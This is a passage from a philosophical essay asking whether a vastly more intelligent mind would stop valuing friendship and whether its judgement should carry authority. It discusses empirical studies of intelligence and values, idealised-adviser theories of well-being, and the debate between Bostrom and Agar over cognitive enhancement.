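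Many of the questions were partly about facts, so the answers don't necessarily show that intelligence changes people's values. One statement was "Pre-school kids suffer if mum works". Two fathers could love their children equally and disagree about this because they have different ideas of what happens at a nursery. If one of them changed his mind after reading about how well the children of working mothers do, he would have changed a belief about how to look after children while keeping the same final value, that his children should be happy.

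A researcher could try to separate the two by asking the father whether he would still object if he learned for certain that small children did just as well when their mothers worked. If he wouldn't, his objection is about means. Otherwise, he must care about something else, perhaps a traditional idea of motherhood that he values for its own sake. The same method would work for racial attitudes. Some people who don't want neighbours of another race have false beliefs about them, and others would still object even if they had no false beliefs.

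Psychologists who study values directly make a similar distinction. *On being better than average in values* describes personal values as broad life goals that guide people and that they use to justify their opinions. It uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which lists ten such values and holds that people's behaviour depends on which ones they put first. How people rank those goals would be better evidence on premise 4 than their views about prison sentences, though some people may want even a broad goal only as a means to another.

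Deary and colleagues raise the more basic worry that brighter people may be better at guessing which answers a researcher would approve of. They suggest testing this by checking whether such people also behave more broad-mindedly.

Li and Kanazawa cite an experiment in which more intelligent people were more likely to refuse to cooperate when strangers played a prisoner's dilemma once and anonymously. In this game, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by refusing, whatever the other does.

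Li and Kanazawa suggest that the brighter players understood better that they would never meet the other person again. If so, some people cooperated because they half-expected a return, and the brighter players had corrected a belief about how to get what they wanted. But a player who cooperated because she wanted the stranger to do well would have no reason to stop once she understood that they would never meet again. The result could also mean that brighter players cared less about strangers, and we can't tell which explanation is right from how often people refused to cooperate. Either way, the game was a one-off between strangers, so the result doesn't directly show how much people value friendship.

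### Siblings and schooling

Bright children's parents are more likely than other parents to have books, money and university degrees, and may have passed their opinions on to them. Adjusting for the father's occupation, as Deary and colleagues did, accounts for only some of these differences.

In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) compared siblings to control for family background. A polygenic score adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here cognitive test performance or years of education. Full sisters get different mixtures of their parents' genes by chance. If the sister with the higher score is usually the more liberal one, the explanation can't be that her parents were richer or had more books.

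According to ZME Science, the study included 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings and 35 pairs with one biological and one adopted sibling. Both IQ and the genetic scores helped predict which sibling would be more liberal. The adopted pairs also grew up in the same home, but the biological pairs come closer to a natural experiment because their genetic differences are a random draw from one set of parents.

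King's College London's twin study *What do polygenic scores really predict* estimates that differences between families account for about half of what polygenic scores predict about educational and cognitive outcomes in the general population. A study that used the scores without comparing siblings could therefore attribute to genes much that comes from the home.

Even comparing siblings doesn't settle whether intelligence itself changes political beliefs. As Edwards explains in PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, the variants may influence those beliefs by some other route. For instance, a variant might make a child more patient, which could help her on tests and also make her more willing to listen to people she disagrees with. In that case, her higher intelligence wouldn't be the reason for her views. The study was also only about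 politics. To test premise 4 in a similar way, researchers would have to check whether the sister with the higher score cared less about her friends.

The best evidence would come from raising some people's intelligence and seeing what happened to their values, but that is hard to do. Anglim and colleagues note that the gains from brain training rarely last or carry over to other tasks, and that raising intelligence seems to require large changes in how people live, especially in childhood. They cite, among other work, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 analysis of how much schooling raises intelligence.

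Schooling is useful here because governments sometimes change how much of it people get. If a country raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16, starting with children born on 1 September, the children born that August and September would be very similar, except that many of the September children would spend an extra year at school. Researchers could give both groups intelligence tests at 30 and ask them about their friends and families. If the September group scored higher but cared just as much about their friends, that would count against premise 4, at least for small increases in intelligence.

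A difference in values would be harder to interpret. An extra year at school also means another year with the same classmates, different teachers and perhaps a different first job. If the September group cared more about friendship or art, the reason might be that they had made better friends or had a good art teacher. To attribute the difference to intelligence, researchers would have to show that the change in pupils' values depended on how much each pupil's reasoning had improved, and not on what else happened that year.

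### Beyond the human range

None of this research shows that more intelligent people reject love, friendship or art, and there are only faint signs that they value them less. But the argument is about a mind that exceeds ours as much as ours exceed those of Sims characters, and nobody in these studies was close to that level of intelligence.

If we extend the trends, the correlation of −0.05 between intelligence and warmth implies that a person with an IQ of 145 would be expected to be 0.15 standard deviations less warm than average, and so still warmer than about 44% of people. The line would not reach the coldest 2% until an IQ of about 700. That number has no meaning, because an IQ describes how someone compares with other people. A score of 145 is one that roughly one person in 740 reaches, but no population could be large enough to give 700 a meaning of that kind. Nor would a score of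 700 describe what such a mind could do.

Li and Kanazawa's results show how quickly this sort of extrapolation can fail. If we extend a straight line through their two groups to an IQ of 130, very sociable people at that level should be about 0.065 standard deviations less satisfied than unsociable ones. But among the Mensa members, who all scored at least that high, those with more friends reported higher wellbeing. The measures differed, so the comparison is rough, but the line seems to have failed within 15 IQ points beyond the data.

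Anglim and colleagues found little sign that the links between personality and intelligence are nonlinear within the range they studied. This makes it less likely that warmth is already starting to fall sharply among the most intelligent people, but it doesn't rule out a change at higher levels of intelligence. The same problem would arise in studying noughts and crosses, which the girl gave up once she knew that careful players always draw. In a class of six-year-olds who haven't worked this out, the brightest may well be the keenest, because they are discovering the most. A psychologist who studied only that class would find that more intelligent children like the game more, and would be wrong to expect the same pattern in their parents.

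A downward trend could be just as misleading. Teenagers who have just learned how film editing works may enjoy films less than their friends because they keep noticing the cuts, but it wouldn't follow that great directors enjoy films least of all. So the slight preference of bright people for less company is only weak evidence for premise 4, as the mathematicians who love their families are only weak evidence against it.

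Besides being within the human range of intelligence, the people in these studies had all been helpless babies whom someone looked after, and nearly all had felt lonely at some time. Perhaps these experiences keep people attached to one another however intelligent they are. If so, the evidence is more relevant to a person who becomes much more intelligent, since she would keep her memories and perhaps most of her feelings, than to an alien or a machine that had never needed anyone.

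Whether Carla could learn from other people's experience would depend on how much the surgeon offered to increase her intelligence. If he could make her as intelligent as the cleverest people alive, she could ask some of them how they felt about their friends. Their answers wouldn't guarantee anything about her own future, but they would be worth having. If he offered to take her as far beyond them as they are beyond Ana, she would have nobody to ask.

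## Is a smarter version of you an authority on what you should value?

Suppose Carla could hear from the woman she'd become after the surgeon's largest operation, and that woman told her that her old friendship had been trivial. Premise 4 would be true, at least of her, but the present Carla would still have to decide whether to accept her future self's judgement. According to premise 5 she should, because a far more intelligent mind's judgement is authoritative about what friendship is worth. Philosophers have developed similar ideas, mostly to explain what makes a person's life go well. Their judges were better-informed people rather than superintelligences.

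### Judges who know both sides

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that some kinds of pleasure were better than others, and that we could find out which by asking people who knew both kinds. He believed that these competent judges prefer the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination to merely bodily ones. According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the general idea behind the test is that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one of them for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that one is better for her, whatever else is true of the two.

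Mill's competent judges get their authority from knowing both of the pleasures they compare, and intelligence alone wouldn't give them that knowledge. The enhanced Carla seems a good candidate because she has lived with both ordinary and vastly greater intelligence, while the present Carla has lived only with ordinary intelligence. But the enhanced Carla would qualify only if she still knew what an evening with her friend used to be like. Many adults remember that they loved playing chase at school but can't recall the thrill, and they'd be poor judges of how good it was. Friendship also does well in Mill's test with the judges we actually have, because he counted the pleasures of feeling among the better ones.

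### From informed desires to informed advice

Later philosophers replaced Mill's judges with a better-informed version of the person whose life is in question. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds two attractive ideas behind these full-information theories: what is good for a person must have some connection with what moves her, and her motives are better guides when she is well informed. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it.

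Richard Brandt developed an influential theory of this kind in a 1979 book. Roughly, the theory is that a person does well to the extent that she gets what her fully informed self would want. An obvious difficulty is that a fully informed person has different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so wouldn't want to look them up.

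Peter Railton avoided this difficulty in 1986 by treating the idealised self as an adviser. On his view, what is good for a person is what her idealised self would want her to want if that self were in her actual position. The idealised self knows the person and her circumstances fully and vividly, and reasons without mistakes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates why the change was needed. A person's fully informed self might long to work on very hard mathematics, but that longing is little evidence of what would be good for her.

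The difference matters a great deal for friendship. Suppose the idealised Carla spends her days on problems that no human could follow, and would find it tedious to hear about the lost passport again. She wouldn't want a friendship with Carla's friend for herself, but she might still tell the actual Carla, "Go and see her on Thursday. You'll both enjoy it, and she's been worried about her test results." In the same way, a doctor who hates swimming can recommend it to a patient with a bad back.

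So on Railton's view, the simulation-game argument has to show that a smarter self would want us to care less about our friendships, not just that she would be bored by them. We can easily imagine outgrowing a pleasure, but it is much harder to say why someone who had outgrown it would advise a person who still enjoys it to give it up.

### Sobel's objections

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach was unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* divides his case into four objections.

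He begins with the problem of too many voices. People's outlooks change over time, so Carla has many idealised selves. The fully informed version of Carla at 25 might advise her to travel for ten years, and the fully informed version at 60 might advise her to stay near her friend. Picking one of these advisers seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh their wishes against each other. A defender who hopes that full information would bring them all into agreement needs a separate argument for that.

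Sobel's next two objections concern how an adviser could get the knowledge she needs. He thinks people can assess some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she would have without it. In his 2009 article he recalls the example of first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first. He thinks the most plausible solution is a series of lives separated by amnesia. The idealised Carla lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end.

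But remembering a life is different from living it. Suppose Carla spends one life as a devout nun and another as a cheerful atheist who runs a bar. When her memories of both lives return, she is neither of these women. She may remember the nun's prayers but be unable to feel what they meant to the nun, so it isn't clear that she can judge how good that life was. Sobel also suspects that the process might drive her mad. We could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone who did would be too unlike Carla to speak for her.

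The defenders have several replies. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the dispute by the writer Gwern, argues that Sobel's case demands a judge who never makes mistakes, which no ethical theory can supply. It also describes Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis, which proposed comparing lives two at a time and accepting a roughly accurate ranking. In another thesis from that year, Anton Tupa doubted that a judge must live a life to assess it, because knowing what something is like does not amount to evaluating it.

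Yudkowsky makes a related point in a comment on the essay crazy88 co-wrote. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want anyone to treat that as a reason to give him heroin now. So having lived a life doesn't always make someone a better judge of it. This is a good reply to Sobel, but it also raises a problem for premise 5. If heroin can lead a person to start valuing something for a bad reason, greater intelligence might lead her to stop valuing something for an equally bad reason, and she could be just as sure of herself in either case.

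### When a superior self looks down

The fourth objection is the closest thing in academic philosophy to the simulation-game argument. Sobel suggests that an idealised self who had known a far higher form of existence might decide that her ordinary self is so limited that it would be better off dead. She might see ordinary life the way we would see our own lives after severe brain damage.

To see why Sobel distrusts this verdict, suppose Carla pictures herself after such an accident, unable to read or follow a film and needing help to get dressed. She shudders and says she'd rather be dead. Then the accident happens. The injured Carla loves the radio, laughs at the nurse's jokes, and lights up when her friend comes in. She has lost a great deal, and her friend is right to grieve. But Carla's earlier horror was a reaction to how different the two lives are, and we can't judge from it how good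 the second one is for the person living it.

The idealised self may make the same mistake about us. She may be even less reliable in our case, because Carla could read novels before her injury, while ordinary people have never had the abilities of a superintelligence.

The simulation-game argument and Sobel's objection start from a similar picture, in which a superior mind looks at ordinary life and is appalled. In the simulation-game argument, that reaction is evidence about our lives, whereas Sobel treats it as evidence that the superior mind is a poor judge of them.

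Yudkowsky thinks the reaction may come from a familiar human bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, and that losses typically count for 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains of the same size. This could affect an idealised self's judgement. Suppose her own life is worth 100 points, Carla's life is worth 40 to Carla, death is worth 0, and losses count double.

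| How the idealised self judges | Carla's life | Death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By how good it is for Carla | 40 | 0 |
| As a loss from her own 100 points | −120 | −200 |
| Carla's life as a loss, death as feeling nothing | −120 | 0 |

Death ranks above Carla's life only in the last row. Even a judge who measured everything as a loss would prefer Carla's life to death if the judge applied that measure to both. The mistake comes from imagining how dreadful it would be to wake up as Carla and comparing that with feeling nothing at all. People may easily make this mistake, since nobody can imagine being dead from the inside.

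Yudkowsky's remedy is to build an idealised judge that assesses outcomes directly and also accurately predicts how the original person would experience them. It would know that Carla doesn't spend her days mourning abilities she never had, and that a small improvement in her life would delight her. Another commenter objects that an idealised self would have no reason to recommend death, since whatever process enhanced her could enhance the original person too. That is a fair point about the advice, but it leaves open what the idealised self thinks of Carla's life if Carla stays as she is. Someone who urges a friend to take a better job may or may not think the present one is worthless.

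We can't dismiss every low opinion of an earlier life as a contrast effect. A woman who leaves a controlling husband may look back in horror on a marriage she used to defend, and we'd normally trust her later view because she can point to things that were bad for her at the time, such as being afraid to phone her sister. If the idealised Carla could point to something similar in the friendship, we should listen. If she can say only that she couldn't bear to live like that now, she is describing her own reaction and hasn't identified anything bad in the friendship.

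### Could one person appreciate every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a different objection to these theories, that the adviser might be too different from the person she was advising. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, illustrates the argument with a tactless woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this affects them, her adviser has to be able to empathise with them, and may then want the woman to be kinder. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive person wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

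This objection assumes that a person's good must not be alien to her. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, also takes this to be the intuition behind desire-based theories of well-being. The simulation-game argument reverses the example by imagining an adviser who cares less about friends than the person she advises. If the tactless woman can ask why she should care what a kinder self wants, Carla can surely ask the same about a colder self.

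Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of close attention to other people and one of stubborn indifference to them requires becoming a different person, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Someone able to appreciate both lives from within would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

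Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist. Gerald Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information theories in a thesis on Rosati's objections, arguing that they can count a person's ideals about who to be among her present motives. Gwern's outline adds that he thought a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different outlooks. That seems possible for someone who has lived two lives or ten, but it is less clear what would be left of Carla after ten thousand.

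Norlin also points out that a theory could use a more modest adviser, who knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept that version. This adviser would still correct the mistake about the sweetheart. But the theory would give no special authority to a superintelligence, because the adviser would have only Carla's capacities.

Sobel later came to think that subjectivists, who hold that things are good for us because we value them, could answer his objections. In a review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, Bramble describes two possible answers. One is to compare lives in pairs, so nobody has to hold every possible life in mind at once. The other is to measure how far a single life satisfies the preferences of the person living it, for example as 74%.

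The second answer would protect Carla from a contemptuous superior self, because her score wouldn't depend on comparing her life with a superintelligence's. If Carla got 74% of what she wanted and the superintelligence got 60%, she would be doing better by that measure. Bramble is unconvinced because he doubts that Carla's preferences about her own life can be well enough informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have had. People who have never left an unhappy village may be satisfied with it only because they can't picture anything else.

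### Which smarter self?

Even if these objections fail, there is more than one way to make Carla smarter. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend idealised values as a basis for machine ethics, but they list the choice of procedure for idealising them as an unsolved problem.

Suppose the surgeon can make Carla vastly more intelligent at one of two points in her life. In the first case, she spends a hundred years getting to know thousands of people and hearing about their friendships before the surgery. In the second, she has the surgery first, spends the hundred years alone with mathematics, and learns about the thousands of people afterwards. Both versions of Carla end up knowing the same facts, but the first treasures friendship while the second finds it quaint, and each thinks the other's values developed wrongly.

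On a full-information theory, the idealised opinion is what makes something good for Carla. So we can't pick the better procedure by asking which is more likely to find a truth about friendship that doesn't depend on anyone's idealised opinion. According to Sobel, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein argued that we can choose between idealisations only by looking at their results, and that doing so requires some independent standard.

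Perhaps Carla should choose the procedure herself, but she may have no settled view, and her first choice could be a mistake. If she discovers that the method she favours would make her despise her friend, she might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. We could instead ask which procedure her idealised self would choose, but we'd first need to know which idealised self to ask. Each of the two Carlas in the example would probably recommend the history that produced her. That doesn't tell us much, since someone brainwashed into loving a dictator might also be grateful for the brainwashing.

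crazy88 and the essay's co-author consider a parliament, an idea they adapt from Bostrom. It would contain many versions of Carla who had developed in different ways, and they would vote and make deals with one another. This gives the many voices a way to reach a decision, and the members don't need amnesia. But somebody has to decide who gets a seat. If most of the possible histories drive Carla mad, choosing members at random would produce a parliament of mad people. The essay also concedes that the parliament may not solve the problem of superior selves who look down on ordinary life. If every member has the same contempt for Carla's life, counting their votes won't remove it.

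Idealised selves can still be useful when they disagree. Nearly all of them would tell Carla not to marry a man who was lying to her, and she'd be foolish to ignore that advice because they disagreed about opera. But when they disagree about something important to her, no further fact about their opinions will settle what she should do, so she has to decide which of them to trust and how far.

That is still true if they agree. Suppose every procedure the surgeon can think of would leave Carla indifferent to her friend. That would be an important and probably alarming fact about Carla. She could take it as a sign that the friendship was never worth much, or that very great intelligence is bad for people like her. Similarly, if she learned that every route up a mountain caused altitude sickness, she might conclude that being that high up was bad for her. She can't tell from the prediction alone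 which response is right.

### Facts, means and final values

A more basic question is why an idealised self should have any authority. According to Sobel, David Enoch raised it in *Why Idealize?* (2005) by comparing desires to a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery and clean the mechanism, because a watch in good condition is more likely to be right. But if my watch determined the correct time, I'd have no reason to check the battery. Enoch argues that subjectivists are in a similar position. If our desires make things good for us, it isn't clear why we should improve the desires first.

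Sobel answers with a test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers let her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that her morning toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They want her to taste what each flavour is really like, and have no correct answer in mind. Sobel thinks idealisation does the same for bigger choices. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted desires to rest on "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

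This is a good reason to listen to someone with more information, but it supports premise 5 less than it may seem to. Suppose the testers had replaced the woman's tongue with a far more sensitive artificial one, and she now found every flavour disgusting. They'd have learned what a person with that tongue likes, but not that she had been wrong to enjoy vanilla.

Similarly, a huge increase in intelligence might show Carla what her friendship is really like, or it might change the part of her that responds to friendship. Sobel's defence of idealisation covers only the first possibility. In his 1994 article, which Murphy (1999) quotes, he worried that the limitations idealising theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Carla's friend matters to her partly because Carla gets lonely, can't manage everything by herself and has limited time. A version of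 Carla without those limitations may know more about friendship but be less able to respond to it.

We can now say more exactly what the smarter Carla is an authority on.

| What she tells the present Carla | Why Carla should believe her |
| --- | --- |
| "That glass contains petrol, not gin." | She knows more about what is in the glass. |
| "Moving to Lisbon won't make you less lonely." | She is better at predicting how Carla will feel. |
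| "Your friend has been reading your letters." | She knows more about the friend, and Carla already cares about trust. |
| "You want to forgive her and to punish her, and you can't do both." | She is better at noticing conflicts between Carla's aims. |
| "Friendship isn't worth wanting for its own sake." | Better knowledge of facts and means doesn't by itself give a reason. |

The third piece of advice could rightly end the friendship, because it gives Carla information about her friend that matters by Carla's own standards. The fourth shows where her wishes conflict, but Carla still has to decide which one to give up. The last row is the only one where the smarter self asks Carla to replace one of her final values because a cleverer person lacks it.

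The line isn't always sharp, because people are often unsure whether they want something for its own sake. If Carla discovered that she never thought about her friend except when she needed a lift, she might realise that she had valued her only as a means. Sobel describes a proposal by Donald Hubin that fits this case. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. So a smarter self might know more than Carla does about what her final values are. But the smarter self would still only be giving evidence about Carla's values, as a close friend sometimes can.

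To get from there to premise 5, a defender must add that greater intelligence also makes a mind a better judge of which things are worth wanting for their own sake. Subjectivists could define a person's good as whatever her most intelligent self would choose for her. But they'd have to justify choosing that self, and Sobel's ice cream test wouldn't help them do it. Realists, who believe in independent truths about value, have a more natural way to defend the extra premise.

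### The realist's case

If value, like the time, doesn't depend on what we think, Enoch's question is easy to answer. We want a better judge for the same reason we want a better watch. Many of the abilities that help people discover other truths also seem useful in ethics. A clever person can follow a long argument, notice when she is making an exception for herself, and keep in mind how a decision will affect thousands of people she'll never meet. Slave owners defended slavery with false beliefs and special pleading, which better reasoners could expose. A realist can argue that a far more intelligent mind would likewise see through some of our excuses.

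Bramble gives two reasons to think there are facts about value for a mind to discover. In one, he imagines a man who knows everything about an innocent person and still doesn't care what happens to her. A subjectivist can call this man cruel or monstrous. Bramble thinks the man is also mistaken, because he has missed the fact that she is worth caring about or has responded to it in the wrong way. If Bramble is right, a person can know all the ordinary facts and still be wrong about a final value.

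Bramble also imagines becoming convinced that nothing matters and that no way the world could go would be better than any other. He thinks this belief would destroy his motivation to live, and that he would feel like a fool for having any desires that remained. A subjectivist has trouble explaining this, because subjectivism implies that his desires give him reasons whether or not anything matters apart from them. Nagel would reply that if nothing matters, that doesn't matter either. But many people who wonder whether their friendships are worthwhile seem to be asking about the friendships themselves, and would be puzzled to hear that the answer depended on what some idealised self happened to want.

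Realism allows premise 5 to be true but doesn't show that it is. As Bostrom noted, a brilliant planner might lack the ability to recognise value. Street's argument also gives us reason to ask how evolution or training could have led any mind to independent truths about value. We trust mathematicians about hard theorems partly because other people can check their proofs, but there is no agreed way to check a claim that friendship is worthless.

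Anyone who wants to use realism to defend the whole simulation-game argument faces a further problem. Suppose Carla is 95% sure that friendship really is valuable, and she is about to consult a superior mind that will call it either valuable or worthless. The table shows what she should expect the mind to say, and how sure she should remain if it says "worthless". It assumes that the mind is equally reliable whichever answer is true.

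| How often the mind is right about final values | Chance that it will say "worthless" | Carla's confidence in friendship if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 23% | 83% |
| 95% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 6% | 16% |

Carla can ignore a mind that is right half the time, because it is no more reliable than a coin flip. If the mind is right 99% of the time, its disagreement should change her opinion, but she should expect it to agree with her. So the more reason she has to accept premise 5, the less reason she has to expect the verdict in premise 4. Someone who began with serious doubts about friendship would get different numbers, but they would have had those doubts before hearing about any superior mind.

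Carla would have to judge the mind's reliability partly from its answers to other questions. If it had already convinced her that she was unfair to her brother, by reminding her of things she had said to him, she'd have some reason to trust it about her friend. But if it had also told her that there was nothing bad about torturing children, she'd have a good reason to stop consulting it.

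## Would cognitive enhancement preserve a person's values?

Carla may decide that a superior mind has no authority over her final values and still be tempted by the surgeon's offer. She would like to remember names, follow difficult books and understand people better. If she could gain these abilities and still care about her friend, she wouldn't need to choose between the opinions of her ordinary self and her enhanced one. So she has to ask how likely the operation is to leave her values unchanged, and what to do if she can't find out.

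Philosophers who discuss such operations usually separate moderate enhancement from radical enhancement. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes Nicholas Agar, who defines moderate enhancement as raising abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, and radical enhancement as raising them far beyond that. A drug that let Carla think as well as Einstein would be moderate enhancement, while the surgeon's largest operation would be radical.

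Values can also change without anyone losing the old ones. Ammann (2023) names the possibilities in *1. Premise one*, and the table applies them to Carla.

| Kind of change | What happens | How it might look for Carla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | A new value takes the place of an old one. | She used to put her friend first, and now puts mathematics first. |
| Development | A new value joins the old ones. | She falls in love with mathematics and cares about her friend as before. |
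| Refinement | An old value becomes more detailed. | She used to think loyalty meant taking her friend's side, and now thinks it can mean telling her she's wrong. |

A large increase in intelligence would probably bring some development and refinement, and few people would mind. Premise 4 predicts something closer to replacement.

### Bostrom's hopes

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) opens with a remark by the philosopher George Berkeley that comes very close to premise 4. Berkeley thought that if we knew what it was like to be an angel for an hour, we'd return to the brightest throne on earth more reluctantly than we would now go down into a dungeon. Bostrom argues that some lives beyond the human range would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people to grow into them, but he doesn't conclude that human life is worthless.

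He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far greater than any human can attain without new technology. The central capacities are the ability to stay healthy, the ability to think, and the ability to enjoy life and respond well to other people. He notes that some posthuman lives could be wretched, just as some human lives are.

One of Bostrom's arguments is that people who are already good at something tend to be the keenest to get better at it. A gifted musician usually practises more than someone with no ear for music. Bostrom infers that greater ability keeps bringing benefits throughout the human range, and that it would be odd if those benefits stopped exactly at the top of it. He admits in a note that the musician may have become so good because she was unusually keen to begin with. In any case, the argument is about whether people want more ability, and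 Carla already wants it but is asking what she would lose by getting it.

Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports seeing plains, forests and the sea. The tribe has reason to think that such a large area contains something valuable, even before anyone explores it. Similarly, a mind with greater capacities could live in many more ways than we can, and it would be surprising if all the best ones were already open to us.

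His most relevant comparison is with growing up. A child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and we may be equally unable to understand emotions that no human brain can have. Then the enhanced Carla might discover a kind of closeness that makes friendship seem rather shallow. But people who grow up and fall in love normally still love their parents, even though they have lost interest in toy diggers. So the comparison gives us reason to expect new values, but we can't tell from it whether Carla would still value friendship.

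Bostrom describes enhancement as strengthening some of a person's attachments and replacing others. In the early stages, the enhanced person feels a deeper warmth for those she loves, and her friends find her more fun. She also stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with her old friends, and finds new ones with whom she can discuss things that seem more important to her. Bostrom says that her life has improved by any reasonable criteria, though her old friends might see the change differently.

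He considers the objection that human art would lose its appeal for someone much more capable than the people who made it. He replies that a listener who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg's difficult music may still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans could create new art for themselves. The musical example shows that a more refined taste needn't drive out a simpler one. It is less reassuring about the old friends, because a friendship, unlike a taste for folk songs, needs regular attention.

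### Staying the same person

Becoming posthuman would be good for Carla only if she were still there to benefit. Bostrom thinks the case for saying that she would be is strongest under these conditions:

- She gains new capacities, or improves old ones, without losing any.
- The changes happen gradually.
- She freely and competently chooses each step.
- She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
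- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

Bostrom thinks she could remain the same person in the ways that matter even if she didn't meet all of these conditions. A child grows into an adult with very different abilities and concerns, and we don't consider this a disaster for the child. People also move abroad, change careers and convert to new religions. He sees no reason to hold technological change to a stricter standard.

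Assuming that the conditions about desires and relationships hold nearly settles Carla's question in advance. If she keeps many of her basic desires and her old friends, most of what she values has survived. Bostrom can assume this because he claims only that becoming posthuman could be good for someone. But Carla has to decide about a particular operation, and she can't assume that it would meet the conditions.

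Bostrom also recognises that a person's commitments can count against enhancement. He imagines that Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even though he would understand more and live longer. Bostrom calls this a special case because a posthuman could still keep most commitments to other people. That may be right about promises to do specific things, such as helping someone move house. But if Carla's friend wants to grow old with someone who is puzzled by the same things she is, an enhanced Carla could keep every promise and still disappoint her.

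### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar thinks enhancement is generally good but that people can have too much of it. He worries especially about what he calls transformative changes, which alter someone's mind or body so much that they ought to evaluate their experiences and achievements differently afterwards. Blackford explains that satisfaction after such a change is a poor test of whether the decision was right. Someone may make a choice that is terrible by all their earlier values and then be delighted with it, because the choice also replaced those values.

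*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* compares Agar's view to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose someone offered to replace Carla's friend with a stranger who was funnier and kinder. Carla could accept that the stranger had these merits and would still refuse, because she cares about this particular friend. Agar gives a similar reason for keeping our present sources of value.

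He combines this with what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. If he is right, the enhanced Carla might be correct to find her old friendship trivial for a being like her, while the present Carla is correct to treasure it. This would be a serious problem for premise 5, because neither could correct the other.

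Blackford doubts that an appeal to the human species gives much support to Agar's case against enhancement. People everywhere tend to love their relatives, feel some empathy for others and want their societies to survive, but their values otherwise differ greatly. Many also resent the limits of human life and would like to escape them. So even if we should judge enhancement by human values, those values may partly favour it. He thinks Agar's real argument concerns the change in a person's outlook, and that this change would be just as worrying if the enhanced person still counted as human.

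Blackford raises a different concern, which matters a great deal to Carla, though he says it isn't Agar's main one. He assumes that we all value our social bonds and the empathy that supports them, and says that enhancement should at least not undermine these. Hughes raises a similar worry in his letter replying to Agar (*Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*), where he asks whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. Hughes wants our descendants to keep their capacity for solidarity, even if this limits what they can choose to become.

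The disagreement is partly about facts. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* gives reasons to doubt that enhancing people's intelligence or slowing their ageing would alter their outlook as severely as Agar predicts. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* points out that computers have already increased our intellectual powers enormously by eighteenth-century standards, and asks whether a thinker of that time who foresaw them would have been right to condemn them. People with computers still have friends. But a computer leaves its owner's brain much as it was, so Carla's laptop can multiply huge numbers without changing how easily she gets bored on the phone.

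### The reversal test

Opponents of cognitive enhancement may have a status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the present state of affairs. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a method for detecting it. They imagine a safe and affordable way to increase human intelligence, and ask those who think the increase would be bad whether a decrease would be good. Hardly anyone thinks so. Someone who opposes both has to believe that, out of all the possible levels, human intelligence happens to be at one where any change would make things worse.

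This would be quite a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord, as quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, reason that only a tiny subset of the values a quantity could take can be "local optima", values better than those on either side, so anyone who claims that we are at one owes us an explanation. By the same test, someone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the present length is just right. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to intelligence and conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong if we judge it by its consequences.

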